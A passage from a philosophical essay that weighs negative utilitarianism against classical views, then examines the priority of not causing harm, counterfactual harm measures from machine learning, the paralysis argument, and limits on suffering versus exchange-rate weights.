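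Vinding replies that words like "threat" and "loss" lead readers to imagine disappointed people, though by assumption nobody is disappointed. To remove any bias towards the existing state of affairs, he starts with no world at all and lets the agent create either blissful beings or perfectly untroubled ones. He doubts that creating the untroubled ones would be wrong. He also quotes the philosopher David Pearce, who says that callousness means indifference to someone's suffering, and that declining to make happy people happier is not callous.

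Vinding's version is fairer than Ord's, but the indifference is still hard to accept. The blissful beings enjoy their lives immensely, while the others are merely untroubled. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally good has to believe, as Epicurus and some Buddhist thinkers did, that a person without troubles has nothing left to gain. Vinding lists several modern philosophers with similar theories, including Christoph Fehige, whose reasons come up in the section on creating happy people. Anyone who agrees with Sidgwick that there is real good above the neutral point will side with Ord.

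The lexical agent would save the utopia, since happiness breaks ties. Ord's second argument adds a single small pain. Someone in the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, and the pleasure of smelling the rose makes up for it. If the agent could prevent the pinprick only by reducing everyone to muzak and potatoes, it would have to do so, even though the person spared the pinprick would also end up much worse off.

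Vinding answers that the pinprick's victim is the moment of experience in which it hurts, and that pleasure at other moments doesn't benefit that moment. This applies Rawls's objection about the separateness of persons to moments within a life. But the argument doesn't fully support Vinding's position, because negative utilitarians also add up suffering across moments. They would accept a dentist's drill now to avoid a longer toothache later, although the relief doesn't benefit the moment of drilling. They need to explain why later relief can justify the pain but later happiness can't. Vinding replies that happiness may have no independent value that could outweigh suffering, and he thinks Ord has given no good argument that it does.

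He also points out that people in an existing utopia would probably want to keep their happiness. A negative utilitarian who counts frustrated preferences as bad could protect the utopia, because taking it away would frustrate far more preferences than the pinprick does. The same agent would still refuse to create a utopia from nothing if it came with one pinprick.

Ord expects supporters of the lexical form to retreat to the threshold view, which holds that a pinprick is too small to override everything else. His argument against that view is in the section on extreme suffering.

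### A unit for both

Ord doubts that the weighted form makes sense. Saying that suffering counts three times as much as happiness requires knowing when an amount of happiness and an amount of suffering are equal, and Ord can think of only two ways to tell. One is to compare how morally good or bad they are, but then equal amounts matter equally by definition, so the weight w can only be 1. The other is to compare how much they add to or take from a person's welfare. Ord thinks this is coherent, but it leads to his final argument.

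Fricke similarly cannot see what would justify an agent in multiplying all pains by three. He thinks a common scale for pleasure and pain can only come from people's own preferences between experiences, such as preferring to have both a certain pleasure and a certain pain rather than neither. Multiplying the pains would distort that scale. He finds it at least intelligible that people might always be wrong to accept suffering for the sake of happiness. He thinks it would be much stranger if they always underestimated, by the same factor, how much happiness is needed to make up for the suffering.

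Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians face the same difficulty, since they too need to say when happiness and suffering are equal. He describes one possible unit, the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in happiness or suffering that a person can detect. Mayerfeld thinks people can judge intuitively when a particular suffering and a particular happiness are roughly the same size. Vinding proposes comparing them by felt intensity, and thinks it is coherent to say that suffering is worse than equally intense happiness is good.

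If intensities can be compared, these replies make the weighted form coherent, but they also bring it closer to classical utilitarianism. Suppose that the figures for the hundred people measured intensity, and that suffering lowered a person's welfare three times as much as equally intense happiness raised it. The ten people recorded at −10 would then each have a welfare of −30. A classical utilitarian would value Today at 900 − 300 = 600, the same value that an agent using w = 3 gets from the recorded figures. The two agents would make the same choice in every case. They would disagree about morality only if the weighted agent gave suffering extra weight on top of how bad it is for the person who suffers.

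### Worse for everyone

Ord's main argument, by his own account, is against this extra weight. It concerns a trade of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness in which everyone would gain. An agent that gives suffering any weight w above 1 has to reject some trades of this kind, because in some of them the happiness gained is greater than the suffering but less than w times as great.

Knutsson cites a similar case that the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö raised against a version of prioritarianism that gives suffering extra weight within a life. If a doctor saved a patient, the rest of her life would have a balance of +100 but a weighted sum of −1. This could happen, for example, if she had 201 units of happiness and 101 of suffering ahead of her and the doctor counted suffering double. The view implies that the doctor should let her die, although her life would be well worth living for her.

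Knutsson doubts that Ord's everyday examples really trade suffering for happiness. A healthy person may not suffer at all while sprinting for a bus. Exercise hurts now but prevents poor sleep and ill health later. Ord's filmgoer who leaves early because of hunger will probably be annoyed at missing the end. The clearest case Knutsson can find is a person who takes money from a medical company to be made ill for a while and spends it on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks it reasonable to advise against that. Fricke, however, considers tattoos, cosmetic surgery and overtime worked to pay for luxuries obvious examples of trading suffering for happiness.

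Vinding adds that people often choose badly, as many smokers do, so accepting a trade doesn't prove that it benefits them. He also thinks negative utilitarians would let people make their own choices in practice, since constant interference would do more harm than good. These are sensible points about real life, but Ord needs only one possible case in which the trade benefits everyone, and he builds that into his example by measuring the trade in units of welfare.

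Knutsson gives two direct replies to the argument. In one, a negative utilitarian can say that suffering is worse for the individual than happiness is good for them, by the same factor that makes it morally worse. If the 5 and the 10 measure intensity and the factor is three, the trade makes each person worse off by 5, and the agent is right to reject it. On this view, Tännsjö's patient has a life that is not worth living. The reply is consistent and fits Harsanyi's premises, which require the same weight for society and the individual. It also makes the dispute one about what is good for people, since suffering gets no moral weight beyond how bad it is for the individual.

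Knutsson's other suggestion is to deny that anything is good or bad *for* an individual. On this view, there are only processes in people's brains and moral claims about which of them an agent should reduce or promote. An act then can't be worse for everyone, because nothing is worse for anyone. But the appeal for help that Popper describes is much weaker if relieving a person's pain is not good for that person.

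### Weighing whole lives

A negative utilitarian can also answer Ord by applying the extra weight to whole lives. The agent first subtracts each person's suffering from their happiness, as Bentham did, then gives extra weight only to balances below zero. Fricke calls the suffering left over "uncompensated". He keeps Popper's claim that one person's pleasure can't make up for another's pain, but allows that a person's pleasures can make up for their own pains.

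Fricke illustrates the idea with two people and three possible worlds. The first two rows show each person's happiness and suffering.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 and 5 | 4 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| Second person | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 6 and 1 |
| Happiness minus suffering | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| All suffering | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Uncompensated suffering | 3 | 2 | 4 |

A classical utilitarian chooses World 3, where the second person's extra happiness outweighs the first person's misery. An agent that minimises all suffering chooses World 1. Yet World 2 is better than World 1 for the first person, who gains two units of happiness for one more unit of suffering, and it is no worse for the second person. An agent that minimises uncompensated suffering chooses World 2, as does an agent that applies the weighted formula to whole lives with w above 1.5.

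This solves Ord's problem as he states it. In his trade, each life improves by 5, so the total rises whatever the weight. More generally, if P and N are calculated from whole lives, P − wN increases whenever someone's lifetime welfare goes up and nobody's goes down.

This has the same drawback as Bentham's method, because suffering inside a good life disappears from the final count. Many people became negative utilitarians because they thought agony mattered in itself, and they will not want to ignore it just because the victim's life is good overall. Fricke points out that an agent that minimised only uncompensated suffering could let happy people suffer greatly as long as their happiness still outweighed their suffering, even if only slightly. He thinks that, to prevent this, the agent must also maximise whatever happiness remains. Even then, it would have to kill happy people if there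 were no other way to prevent uncompensated suffering.

The repair is also incomplete when people don't know how their lives will turn out. Suppose a hundred people can each have a life at 0 or take an even chance of a life at +10 or −4. The gamble averages +3, so it is better for each person if welfare is measured as Bernoulli's Hypothesis requires. If fifty win and fifty lose, an agent with w = 3 scores the result at 500 − 600 = −100 and chooses the lives at 0. It again rejects something better for everyone, this time a prospect rather than an outcome. It could avoid this by giving bad lives the same extra weight when judging each person's own gamble, but that would be Knutsson's first reply again.

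Applying the weight to whole lives also makes the agent an unusual kind of prioritarian. It gives bad lives priority over good ones, but it gives no more weight to a unit of wellbeing for someone at −50 than to a unit for someone at −1.

### Bliss or torture

Ord's cases involve a utopia and private trades. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, observes that many standard objections to negative utilitarianism have close analogues against the classical view, and so do little to show which view is better. He therefore looks for a case that classical utilitarians can't be accused of getting wrong in the same way.

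In his "Bliss versus Torture", the same people live for the same length of time in both outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century with no pleasure or pain. Suppose a pinprick causes 1 unit of pain and the torture causes a billion. With more than a billion people, the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, so an agent that minimises total pain must choose the torture. Using happiness to break ties doesn't change this, because the two totals of pain differ.

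Gustafsson thinks the blissful outcome is better by almost any plausible standard. It is more equal, the worst-off person does better and there is less torture. It is also overwhelmingly in everyone's interest, assuming everyone would strongly prefer to live in it. In the other outcome, even someone who escapes the torture gives up a century of bliss to avoid a pinprick.

The case is a very strong objection to an agent that adds up every pain and uses happiness only to break ties, if at all, but a much weaker one to the other versions. An agent using the weighted formula chooses bliss unless w is so high that one pinprick outweighs a century of happiness. An agent that weighs whole lives chooses bliss at any weight, because all the blissful lives are far above zero.

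Vinding defends a different response in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*. If torture is worse than any number of pinpricks, a negative utilitarian can reject the torture without giving happiness any weight. He thinks choosing the torture seems repugnant mainly because it is done to prevent minor pains. If the century before each small pain were neutral rather than blissful, a classical utilitarian would also choose to have one person tortured to spare a large enough population those pains.

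Vinding then offers a case against the classical view. In one outcome, everyone spends a century in a neutral state. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. For a classical utilitarian, the fifty years of pleasure cancel the fifty years of torture, and with enough people the tiny pleasures outweigh the one person's century of torture. A classical utilitarian must therefore choose the second outcome, even though everyone in it is tortured.

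Many people will find this at least as hard to accept as Gustafsson's case. The two cases differ, though, because everyone except one person gains slightly from the second outcome by the classical utilitarian's measure, whereas Gustafsson's negative utilitarian chooses torture when everyone would be better off with bliss. Vinding replies that classical utilitarians may be wrong about who gains, since he expects most people to refuse fifty years of torture on those terms. He adds that Epicureans and many Buddhists would deny that bliss with a pinprick is better than a life without pain.

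In a footnote, Gustafsson considers a milder case, with tiny pains and pleasures in place of torture and intense pleasure. He answers that if the pleasures are as intense as the pains and there are more of them, they should outweigh the pains, and that anyone who disagrees may be imagining pleasures that are too weak. Vinding objects that this assumes pleasure can cancel pain. Gustafsson's answer is also harder to apply to the fifty years of torture, because someone can imagine the most intense pleasure and still doubt that it would make up for the torture.

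## Putting the duty not to cause harm first

An agent that ranks outcomes by the happiness and suffering in them will cause harm whenever this improves the total. On the train, for example, it would take the sleeping stranger's painkiller and give it to the woman with toothache. Many people would object because they think an agent's first duty is to avoid harming others.

### Ross's two duties

The philosopher W. D. Ross set out a classic version of this view in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and repaying kindness, and should fulfil each one unless it conflicts with a weightier one. Two of these are beneficence, the duty to make others better off, and non-maleficence, the duty not to injure them. Ross thought non-maleficence was more binding, so it is normally wrong to steal from one person to give alms to another.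 He offered no formula for weighing the duties and left hard cases to judgement.

In the invented world of a hundred people, non-maleficence rules out killing everyone to reach Empty. It permits both Relief and Boost, since neither leaves anyone worse off than Today. An agent that accepts Ross's duties therefore still has to decide how much suffering matters relative to happiness, but only when choosing among the options that non-maleficence allows.

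In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating argues that the law gives avoiding harm a similar priority. American safety regulations often require more precaution than is efficient, which critics who think only welfare ultimately matters call irrational. Keating instead defends the priority by appealing to autonomy. But autonomy may also be a reason to relieve severe suffering, since a person in agony has little control over their life whether or not anyone caused the pain.

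### Doing and allowing

Pushing a man into a river seems worse than failing to pull him out, even if he drowns either way. *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh, 2020) defends the general principle that the moral reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. Philosophers call this principle the doctrine of doing and allowing. Unruh traces the name to Warren Quinn in 1989, although Philippa Foot had discussed the distinction in the 1960s.

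An agent can do harm without moving. In a case by Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first person gets up. If the first person stays put, they seem to kill the person underneath. On Fiona Woollard's account, an agent does harm only if some fact about its behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the harm. The weight of a body on someone's chest is part of such a sequence, but a bystander's failure to jump into a river to save someone from drowning normally isn't.

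Many consequentialists see no moral difference between killing someone and letting them die, because the victim dies either way. Quinn answered that people's bodies and lives would not really be their own if others could damage them whenever that did more good. This is a good reason to limit what agents may do to people, but it doesn't show how strict the limit should be.

### Side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick distinguished two ways an agent might take a prohibition seriously. It could try to minimise the number of violations, whoever commits them, or it could treat the prohibition as a side constraint, which limits what the agent itself may do in pursuit of any goal. In the earlier case of someone who can prevent two killings only by killing an innocent person himself, an agent that minimises killings would kill that person, while an agent with a side constraint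 against killing would refuse. A side constraint also differs from a cap on total suffering, which limits how bad the world may become rather than what one agent may do.

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. It can forbid a killing even when allowing it would mean fewer killings, which seems odd if the reason for forbidding it is that killing is so bad. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Bruns (2021) notes in a doctoral thesis on the paradox that such prohibitions match widely shared moral intuitions.

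Nozick answered with his complaint about using one person for the benefit of others. As with Relief and Boost, those who lose out could reply that nobody compensates them either. A defender of constraints can say that the two victims' complaint is against their killer, but this only settles whom they should blame. The victims might still ask why the agent's refusal to kill matters more than saving an extra life. Frances Kamm proposed that if the agent could permissibly kill one person to save two, everyone would have a lower moral status, because anyone could permissibly be killed in this way. That may be true, but people would also have a stronger claim to be rescued, and it isn't obvious which status is worth more.

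Nozick left open whether an agent may break a constraint to avert a catastrophe. An absolute constraint also causes problems in ordinary life, because almost everything we do carries some risk to others. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that strict principles against harming people would rule out all action if they applied to everyday risks. She concludes that we can regulate risky conduct only by letting small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. For example, a driver who takes children to school accepts a risk of seriously harming someone in return for small benefits to the children.

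### The harm-benefit asymmetry

A more moderate view gives extra weight to harm the agent causes, without absolutely forbidding it. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, illustrate this with a case from Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, but he can reach them in time only by taking a narrow path and driving over someone who cannot get out of the way. Most people think he must stop.

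The doctrine of doing and allowing doesn't fully explain why. As Shelly Kagan pointed out, a driver who carries on kills one person but also actively saves five, and the doctrine doesn't cover how doing harm compares with doing good. The explanation also needs the harm-benefit asymmetry, the principle that reasons against causing a harm are stronger than reasons for causing a benefit of the same size.

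If such reasons simply add up, the reason against killing one person must be at least five times as strong as the reason for saving one. But if its strength is finite, saving enough people will outweigh it. If it is ten times as strong, the driver may not kill one person to save five but may do so to save eleven. Absolutists object to any such number, while moderates accept one because the alternative is to let a million people die rather than kill one.

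### Counterfactual harm

An agent can apply such a weight only if it can measure the harm it causes. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed a measure for use in machine learning. It compares how a person fares after the agent's act, a, with how the same person would have fared after a default act, a₀. If U(a) and U(a₀) are the person's utilities in the two cases, then

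harm: h(a) = max{0, U(a₀) − U(a)}

benefit: b(a) = max{0, U(a) − U(a₀)}.

The comparison uses a causal model, which specifies how a person's outcome depends on the act and on background factors such as their constitution. One keeps the background factors as they were, replaces the act with the default, and works out what would have happened. An agent that has not yet acted averages over all the possible background factors, weighted by their probability. Writing E for this average, Richens and colleagues prove that

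E[b(a)] − E[h(a)] = E[U(a)] − E[U(a₀)].

In any one case, the act leaves the person better off, worse off or the same, so at least one of b and h is zero and b − h equals U(a) − U(a₀). Averaging over all cases proves the theorem. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to causing more harm if the benefit it causes increases by the same amount.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The table shows the outcomes for a hundred patients, assuming that neither treatment's effect depends on whether the patient would have survived untreated.

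| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have lived anyway, and live | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived anyway, but die | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died, but live | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died, and die | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 50 | 80 | 80 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8, which is 0.3 more than no treatment. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, because out of every hundred patients it kills ten who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

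### Adding a penalty

To make the agent favour it too, they subtract a penalty:

V(a) = U(a) − λh(a).

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. By the theorem, the agent now prefers an act to the default only if the expected benefit is more than 1 + λ times the expected harm. Treatment 1 is still worth 0.8, but Treatment 2 is worth 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent chooses Treatment 1 whenever λ is positive.

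The formula also applies to the passenger on the train if we add up benefits and harms across people. Moving the painkiller benefits the woman by 7 units and harms the stranger by 3, so the passenger should leave it alone if λ is above about 1.33. λ must be at least 4 to stop Foot's driver.

The penalty breaks the tie between the two treatments, but in other cases it leads to more deaths. If researchers improved Treatment 2 so that it cured 90% of patients and killed 10%, its expected utility would rise to 0.9 and its expected harm would fall to 0.05. An agent with λ = 1 would now choose Treatment 2. An agent with λ = 3 would still choose Treatment 1, which would avoid killing five patients in every hundred who would have lived untreated, but would let ten more in every hundred die than under Treatment 2.

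Every patient would have a better chance of survival with the improved Treatment 2. The agent with λ = 3 therefore violates ex-ante Pareto, the premise in Harsanyi's theorem that a prospect is better overall if it is better for everyone. Before anyone knows who will die, a patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to want a doctor who decides this way. This is a serious objection to heavily penalising risks that people would accept for their own good. The objection is weaker when the agent already knows who will be harmed, as the driver does.

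### What an agent needs to know

A trial can't measure the harm that Treatment 2 causes, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it. The drug's expected harm would be 0 if it killed only patients who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if it killed only patients who would have lived without it. A trial would find 80% survival in either case. The figure of 0.1 depends on an assumption about how the drug works, so the agent needs a causal model.

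Counting a death after Treatment 2 as worse than a death after Treatment 1 avoids the need for a model, but works only until circumstances change. If the disease changed so that Treatment 1 became the dangerous one, the rule would favour the wrong treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for every objective that depends only on the circumstances, the act and its actual result, there is some change after which an agent pursuing it may cause extra harm without any gain in expected utility. Penalising h directly never has this effect, provided that the causal model is correct.

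Harm aversion also differs from ordinary caution. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so that a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2000. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the extra $10, and it cancels the investment if it is cautious enough, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return.

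But a penalty on harm does not guarantee moderation. On these figures, the harm-averse assistant still multiplies the investment by 20 whenever λ is below about 12, because the expected gains outweigh even a heavily weighted harm.

Richens and colleagues also applied their measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model, fitted to data from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms will improve at each daily dose. They compared each dose with taking no drug and calculated the best dose for λ = 0, 10 and 100. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no penalty for harm (λ = 0) and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Giving up 0.2% of the average improvement halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduced it by 90%.

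The trade gives up so little average improvement partly because of the shape of the curve. Near the best dose, a small reduction hardly changes the average improvement, while the expected harm still falls steeply. Something similar should happen with any drug whose harm is still rising at the dose with the best average effect. The exact percentages are less certain, since they depend on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have done without the drug. The calculation also bases utility only on symptoms, so it leaves out other side effects.

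### Choosing a baseline

All these figures depend on which act is treated as the default. Richens and colleagues describe Alice, who decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the default is giving him nothing, she has not harmed him. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural default is to hand over the clubs, and she harms him by keeping them. In both cases Bob would have had the clubs if she had acted differently. The default differs because Bob is entitled to the clubs only in the second case, so an agent needs some view about what people owe each other before it can measure harm.

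Another difficulty arises when something else would have caused the same damage. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him, he is no worse off than if Alice had left him alone. Similarly, Treatment 2 kills twenty patients in every hundred, but the simple measure counts only ten of them as harmed, because the disease would have killed the other ten. Richens and colleagues deal with the robbery by measuring only the direct effect of Alice's act, holding fixed the fact that Eve did not rob him.

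They do not use this method everywhere. Suppose Alice shoots Bob to stop Eve from torturing him to death. The direct effect of the shot is harmful, but they think the overall effect matters here, and overall Bob is better off. When Alice instead steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents Eve from stealing $2, they use the direct effect and conclude that Alice harmed him. The two cases have the same causal structure, so the agent cannot determine from the causal model which measure to use.

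Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that this gives whoever builds the model too much freedom to choose the answer. They also object to defining harm relative to a default act. A doctor might follow clinical guidelines and prescribe a drug that causes a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default act, the doctor has by definition done no harm, yet the prescription clearly harmed the patient.

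Beckers and colleagues replace the default act with a default utility, d, a level of welfare against which to judge the result. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person's utility in the actual outcome is below d.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

If d is the patient's condition before treatment, the allergic reaction counts as harm even though the doctor followed the guidelines. The causal condition deals with rival causes by letting us hold other facts fixed. In a case from Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. By the same reasoning, if d is the utility of survival, Treatment 2 harms all twenty patients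 it kills.

Harm is strict if it meets a further condition, that the alternative would not have turned out even worse. Beckers and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car with a stationary car in its path. It steers into a fence and injures its passenger, Bob, whose utility is 0.5. His utility would have been 1 if he were unhurt and 0 if his car had hit the other one. If d is 1, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob claims that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him.

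A default utility handles the doctor's case better than a default act does, but someone still has to choose it. Beckers and colleagues point out that withholding a tip harms an American waiter, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a European country where tips are unusual. They count this flexibility as an advantage, and it makes disagreements easier to state. For an agent that puts the duty not to cause harm first, the flexibility is also a risk, since a badly chosen default can make a harmful act look harmless. Richens and colleagues reply that under Beckers and colleagues' definition some harmless acts count as harmful, and that the definition cannot be applied to problems such as their own dosing model, where the dose can take any value.

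### The paralysis argument

An agent could take doing nothing as its default. Doing nothing would then cause no harm by definition, and MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the agent could permissibly do almost nothing else.

The argument begins with a drive to the supermarket, which slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which of 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Each drive carries a significant risk of changing a conception in this way. The new person will affect other people's lives, including when those people have children, so the effects of the drive spread through later generations.

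Some of these effects will be terrible. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures suggesting that an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that three in every thousand accidents are fatal. Over the centuries, the drive to the supermarket may lead to hundreds or thousands of deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and it may prevent as many. The driver has no reason to expect the harm from these effects to be greater or less than the benefit.

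For a classical utilitarian, the unforeseen good and bad effects of driving to buy groceries cancel out and only the groceries matter, but the effects don't cancel for an agent that gives extra weight to harm it causes. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to rolling a pair of magic dice that will either save a stranger's life or kill a stranger, with about equal probability, and the roller gets $1 either way. Most non-consequentialists would say that nobody should roll the dice, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone.

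Harms and benefits will also occur if the agent stays at home, but the agent will then merely allow them. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, allowing harm is less serious than causing it. The argument also needs the premise that benefits do not become less important in the same way when the agent merely allows them. MacAskill and Mogensen defend this premise with a case in which an agent can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let another rescuer use it to save five. Clearly, the five should get it, but the agent would have to save the one if the difference between saving people and letting others save them mattered as much as the difference between killing and letting die.

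The formula for the harm penalty shows how little extra weight the argument needs. Let g be the foreseeable benefit of an act, and suppose its unforeseen benefits and harms are each expected to come to M. Compared with doing nothing, the act is worth

g + M − (1 + λ)M = g − λM.

If the groceries are worth 1 unit and M is 1000, even a λ of 0.01 gives the drive a value of −9. Saving a child's life has a much larger g, but it also has a larger M, because the rest of the child's life and the lives of all the child's descendants become effects of the rescue. The principles therefore imply that the agent should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the principles.

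### Escaping paralysis

James Lenman gave the most natural response, which is that agents can ignore consequences they cannot foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that "unforeseeable" cannot simply mean "below some fixed probability". Someone might disregard a tiny chance that pressing a button will kill one person, but should reconsider if they learn that it could kill a million. This rules out a fixed threshold, but not every way of separating a known danger from complete ignorance about which option is more dangerous.

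Deontologists might also deny that the driver does the distant harm, since it results from other people's free choices through a very long chain of causes. But selling weapons to a murderous dictator is wrong even though the dictator decides whom to kill. And someone who presses a button on a box of millions of unknown mechanisms, knowing that a spectator will die as a result, has killed the spectator. So neither other people's free choices nor complicated causes are an excuse in themselves. In both cases, however, the agent knows that the act will lead to death, while the driver has no idea whether staying at home would lead to more deaths or fewer.

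Another reply is that the drive cannot make people worse off if they would not have existed without it. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the new people affect many others who would have existed anyway, and that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owed their existence to the drive. Before then, the drive would harm more than enough people for the argument to apply.

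Staying at home also leads to a particular future that would not otherwise have happened, so it may be a way of doing harm too. On Bennett's theory, an agent makes something happen if it would not have happened after most of the other movements open to the agent. The exact future that follows from sitting still meets this test. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that the individual events in that future may not meet it, since each might have followed from most other movements too. They are not fully confident that their argument implies that we should stay still, but they suspect that it otherwise implies something almost as unattractive, such as that we should never plan anything.

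Changing the baseline doesn't help much. Suppose the baseline is the agent's usual routine instead of inaction. The weekly drive to the supermarket then counts as harmless, but any departure from routine, including staying at home or giving money to a hospital, brings the same penalty of λM, so the agent could never change its habits.

In the blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Chappell discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that deontologists rely on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm an agent intends, as an end or a means, is harder to justify than harm it merely foresees. Drivers do not intend any of the distant deaths, so the doctrine gives them no special reason to stay at home. But Foot's driver does not intend the death of the person on the path either, and most deontologists want to forbid him to drive on. Chappell suspects that people object to that killing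 mainly because the victim is visible. If visibility is a poor reason for giving a harm extra weight, the case for the harm-benefit asymmetry is weaker even in situations that raise no worry about paralysis.

The most promising reply limits the extra weight to acts that put someone at greater risk. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh argues that, other things being equal, doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour does not increase anyone's risk of harm as judged beforehand. A trip to the supermarket is as likely to help any given future person as to hurt them, so its distant harms get no extra weight and M cancels out. But Foot's driver greatly increases the risk to the person in front of him.

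MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered a related proposal and objected to it with a case from Kamm. A town could buy an ambulance that will not brake for a pedestrian if stopping would cause more than one patient on board to die. Everyone in the town might be safer with this ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to use it. This intuition is less reliable than they suggest. People accept vaccination programmes that cause a few fatal reactions, because each person is safer with the vaccine than without it. Unruh's principle would also let a doctor give the improved version of Treatment 2, which seems right.

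The magic dice are a harder case for her. If chance picks both the person who might die and the person who might be saved from the same large population, rolling the dice puts nobody at greater risk. Her principle then seems to permit rolling them for a dollar. Defenders could accept this or find another objection to gambling with lives for trivial gains, but such an objection could bring back the supermarket problem.

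MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another solution. They suggest that an agent is permitted to act if it aims to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction, because the expected good may then be large enough to compete with the unforeseen harm. This would make morality extremely demanding, since any activity without such an aim would remain forbidden.

It is also doubtful that the agent would escape. It would do so only if the expected benefits of its project, including unforeseen ones, were more than 1 + λ times the expected harms. If λ is 4, the lowest value that stops Foot's driver, the benefits must be more than five times the harms. A project that makes a long future more likely also makes the harms in that future more likely, and nobody knows whether the ratio of benefits to harms would be anywhere near five to one.

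## Keeping the two aims separate

The formulas discussed so far all reduce an option to one number, and each needs a weight that is hard to justify. An agent that doubts whether any single weight is right can keep separate scores for happiness and suffering.

Two scores are enough to rule out some options. One option dominates another if it is better on one score and no worse on the other. In the invented world of a hundred people, Relief dominates both Today and Empty, and Boost dominates Today. Nothing dominates Relief, Boost or Growth. An agent that wants more happiness and less suffering should choose one of these three, but it needs a further rule to decide which.

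### A limit on suffering

The agent could set a limit, c, on total suffering and look for as much happiness as possible within it:

maximise P subject to N ≤ c.

If c is 0, the agent chooses Relief over Empty, the only other option without suffering. It chooses Boost if c is 100 and Growth if c is 150.

A limit can select an option that no weighted sum would. Boost, for example, never ranks first by P − wN for any weight w, because it beats Relief only if w is below 2.7 and Growth only if w is above 4.6.

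To see why, suppose the agent could take a lottery with a two-thirds chance of Growth and a one-third chance of Relief. Average suffering would be 100, the same as in Boost, but average happiness would be about 1233 instead of 1170, so the lottery would have a higher average score than Boost at every weight. Since that score is an average of the scores for Growth and Relief, at least one of them must also score higher than Boost.

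Whether this counts against Boost depends on the purpose of the limit. An agent that only has to keep average suffering at 100 should prefer the lottery. But the lottery leads to 150 units of suffering two times out of three, so an agent that wants to be sure of staying within the limit should choose Boost.

### The exchange rate behind a limit

Engineers often solve problems of this kind by turning the limit into a penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the standard form, which in the notation used here is

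P − μ(N − c).

The number μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty for each unit of suffering. One chooses μ so that an agent that maximises this expression reaches the limit on suffering without exceeding it.

Suppose an agent can choose any level of suffering N, and the most happiness it can achieve at that level is 900 + 60√N. If it limits suffering to 100 units, it can achieve 1500 units of happiness. The slope, 30/√N, is 3 at that point, so the multiplier is 3 and raising the limit by one unit would add about 3 units of happiness. An agent with no limit that gives suffering a weight of w = 3 would also stop at 100, because any further unit of suffering would bring less than 3 units of happiness. So an agent that adopted the limit to avoid naming an exchange rate makes the same choice as one whose exchange rate is 3.

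The two agents would act differently if circumstances changed. Suppose the most happiness available rose to 900 + 120√N. The agent with the weight would accept 400 units of suffering. The agent with the limit would stay at 100, even though one more unit of suffering would bring almost 6 more units of happiness. A weight fixes the exchange rate between happiness and suffering, so the amount of suffering depends on circumstances, while a limit does the reverse.

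When options are few and far apart, there may be no such value of μ. No value of μ makes Boost the best of the five options, for the same reason that no value of w does.

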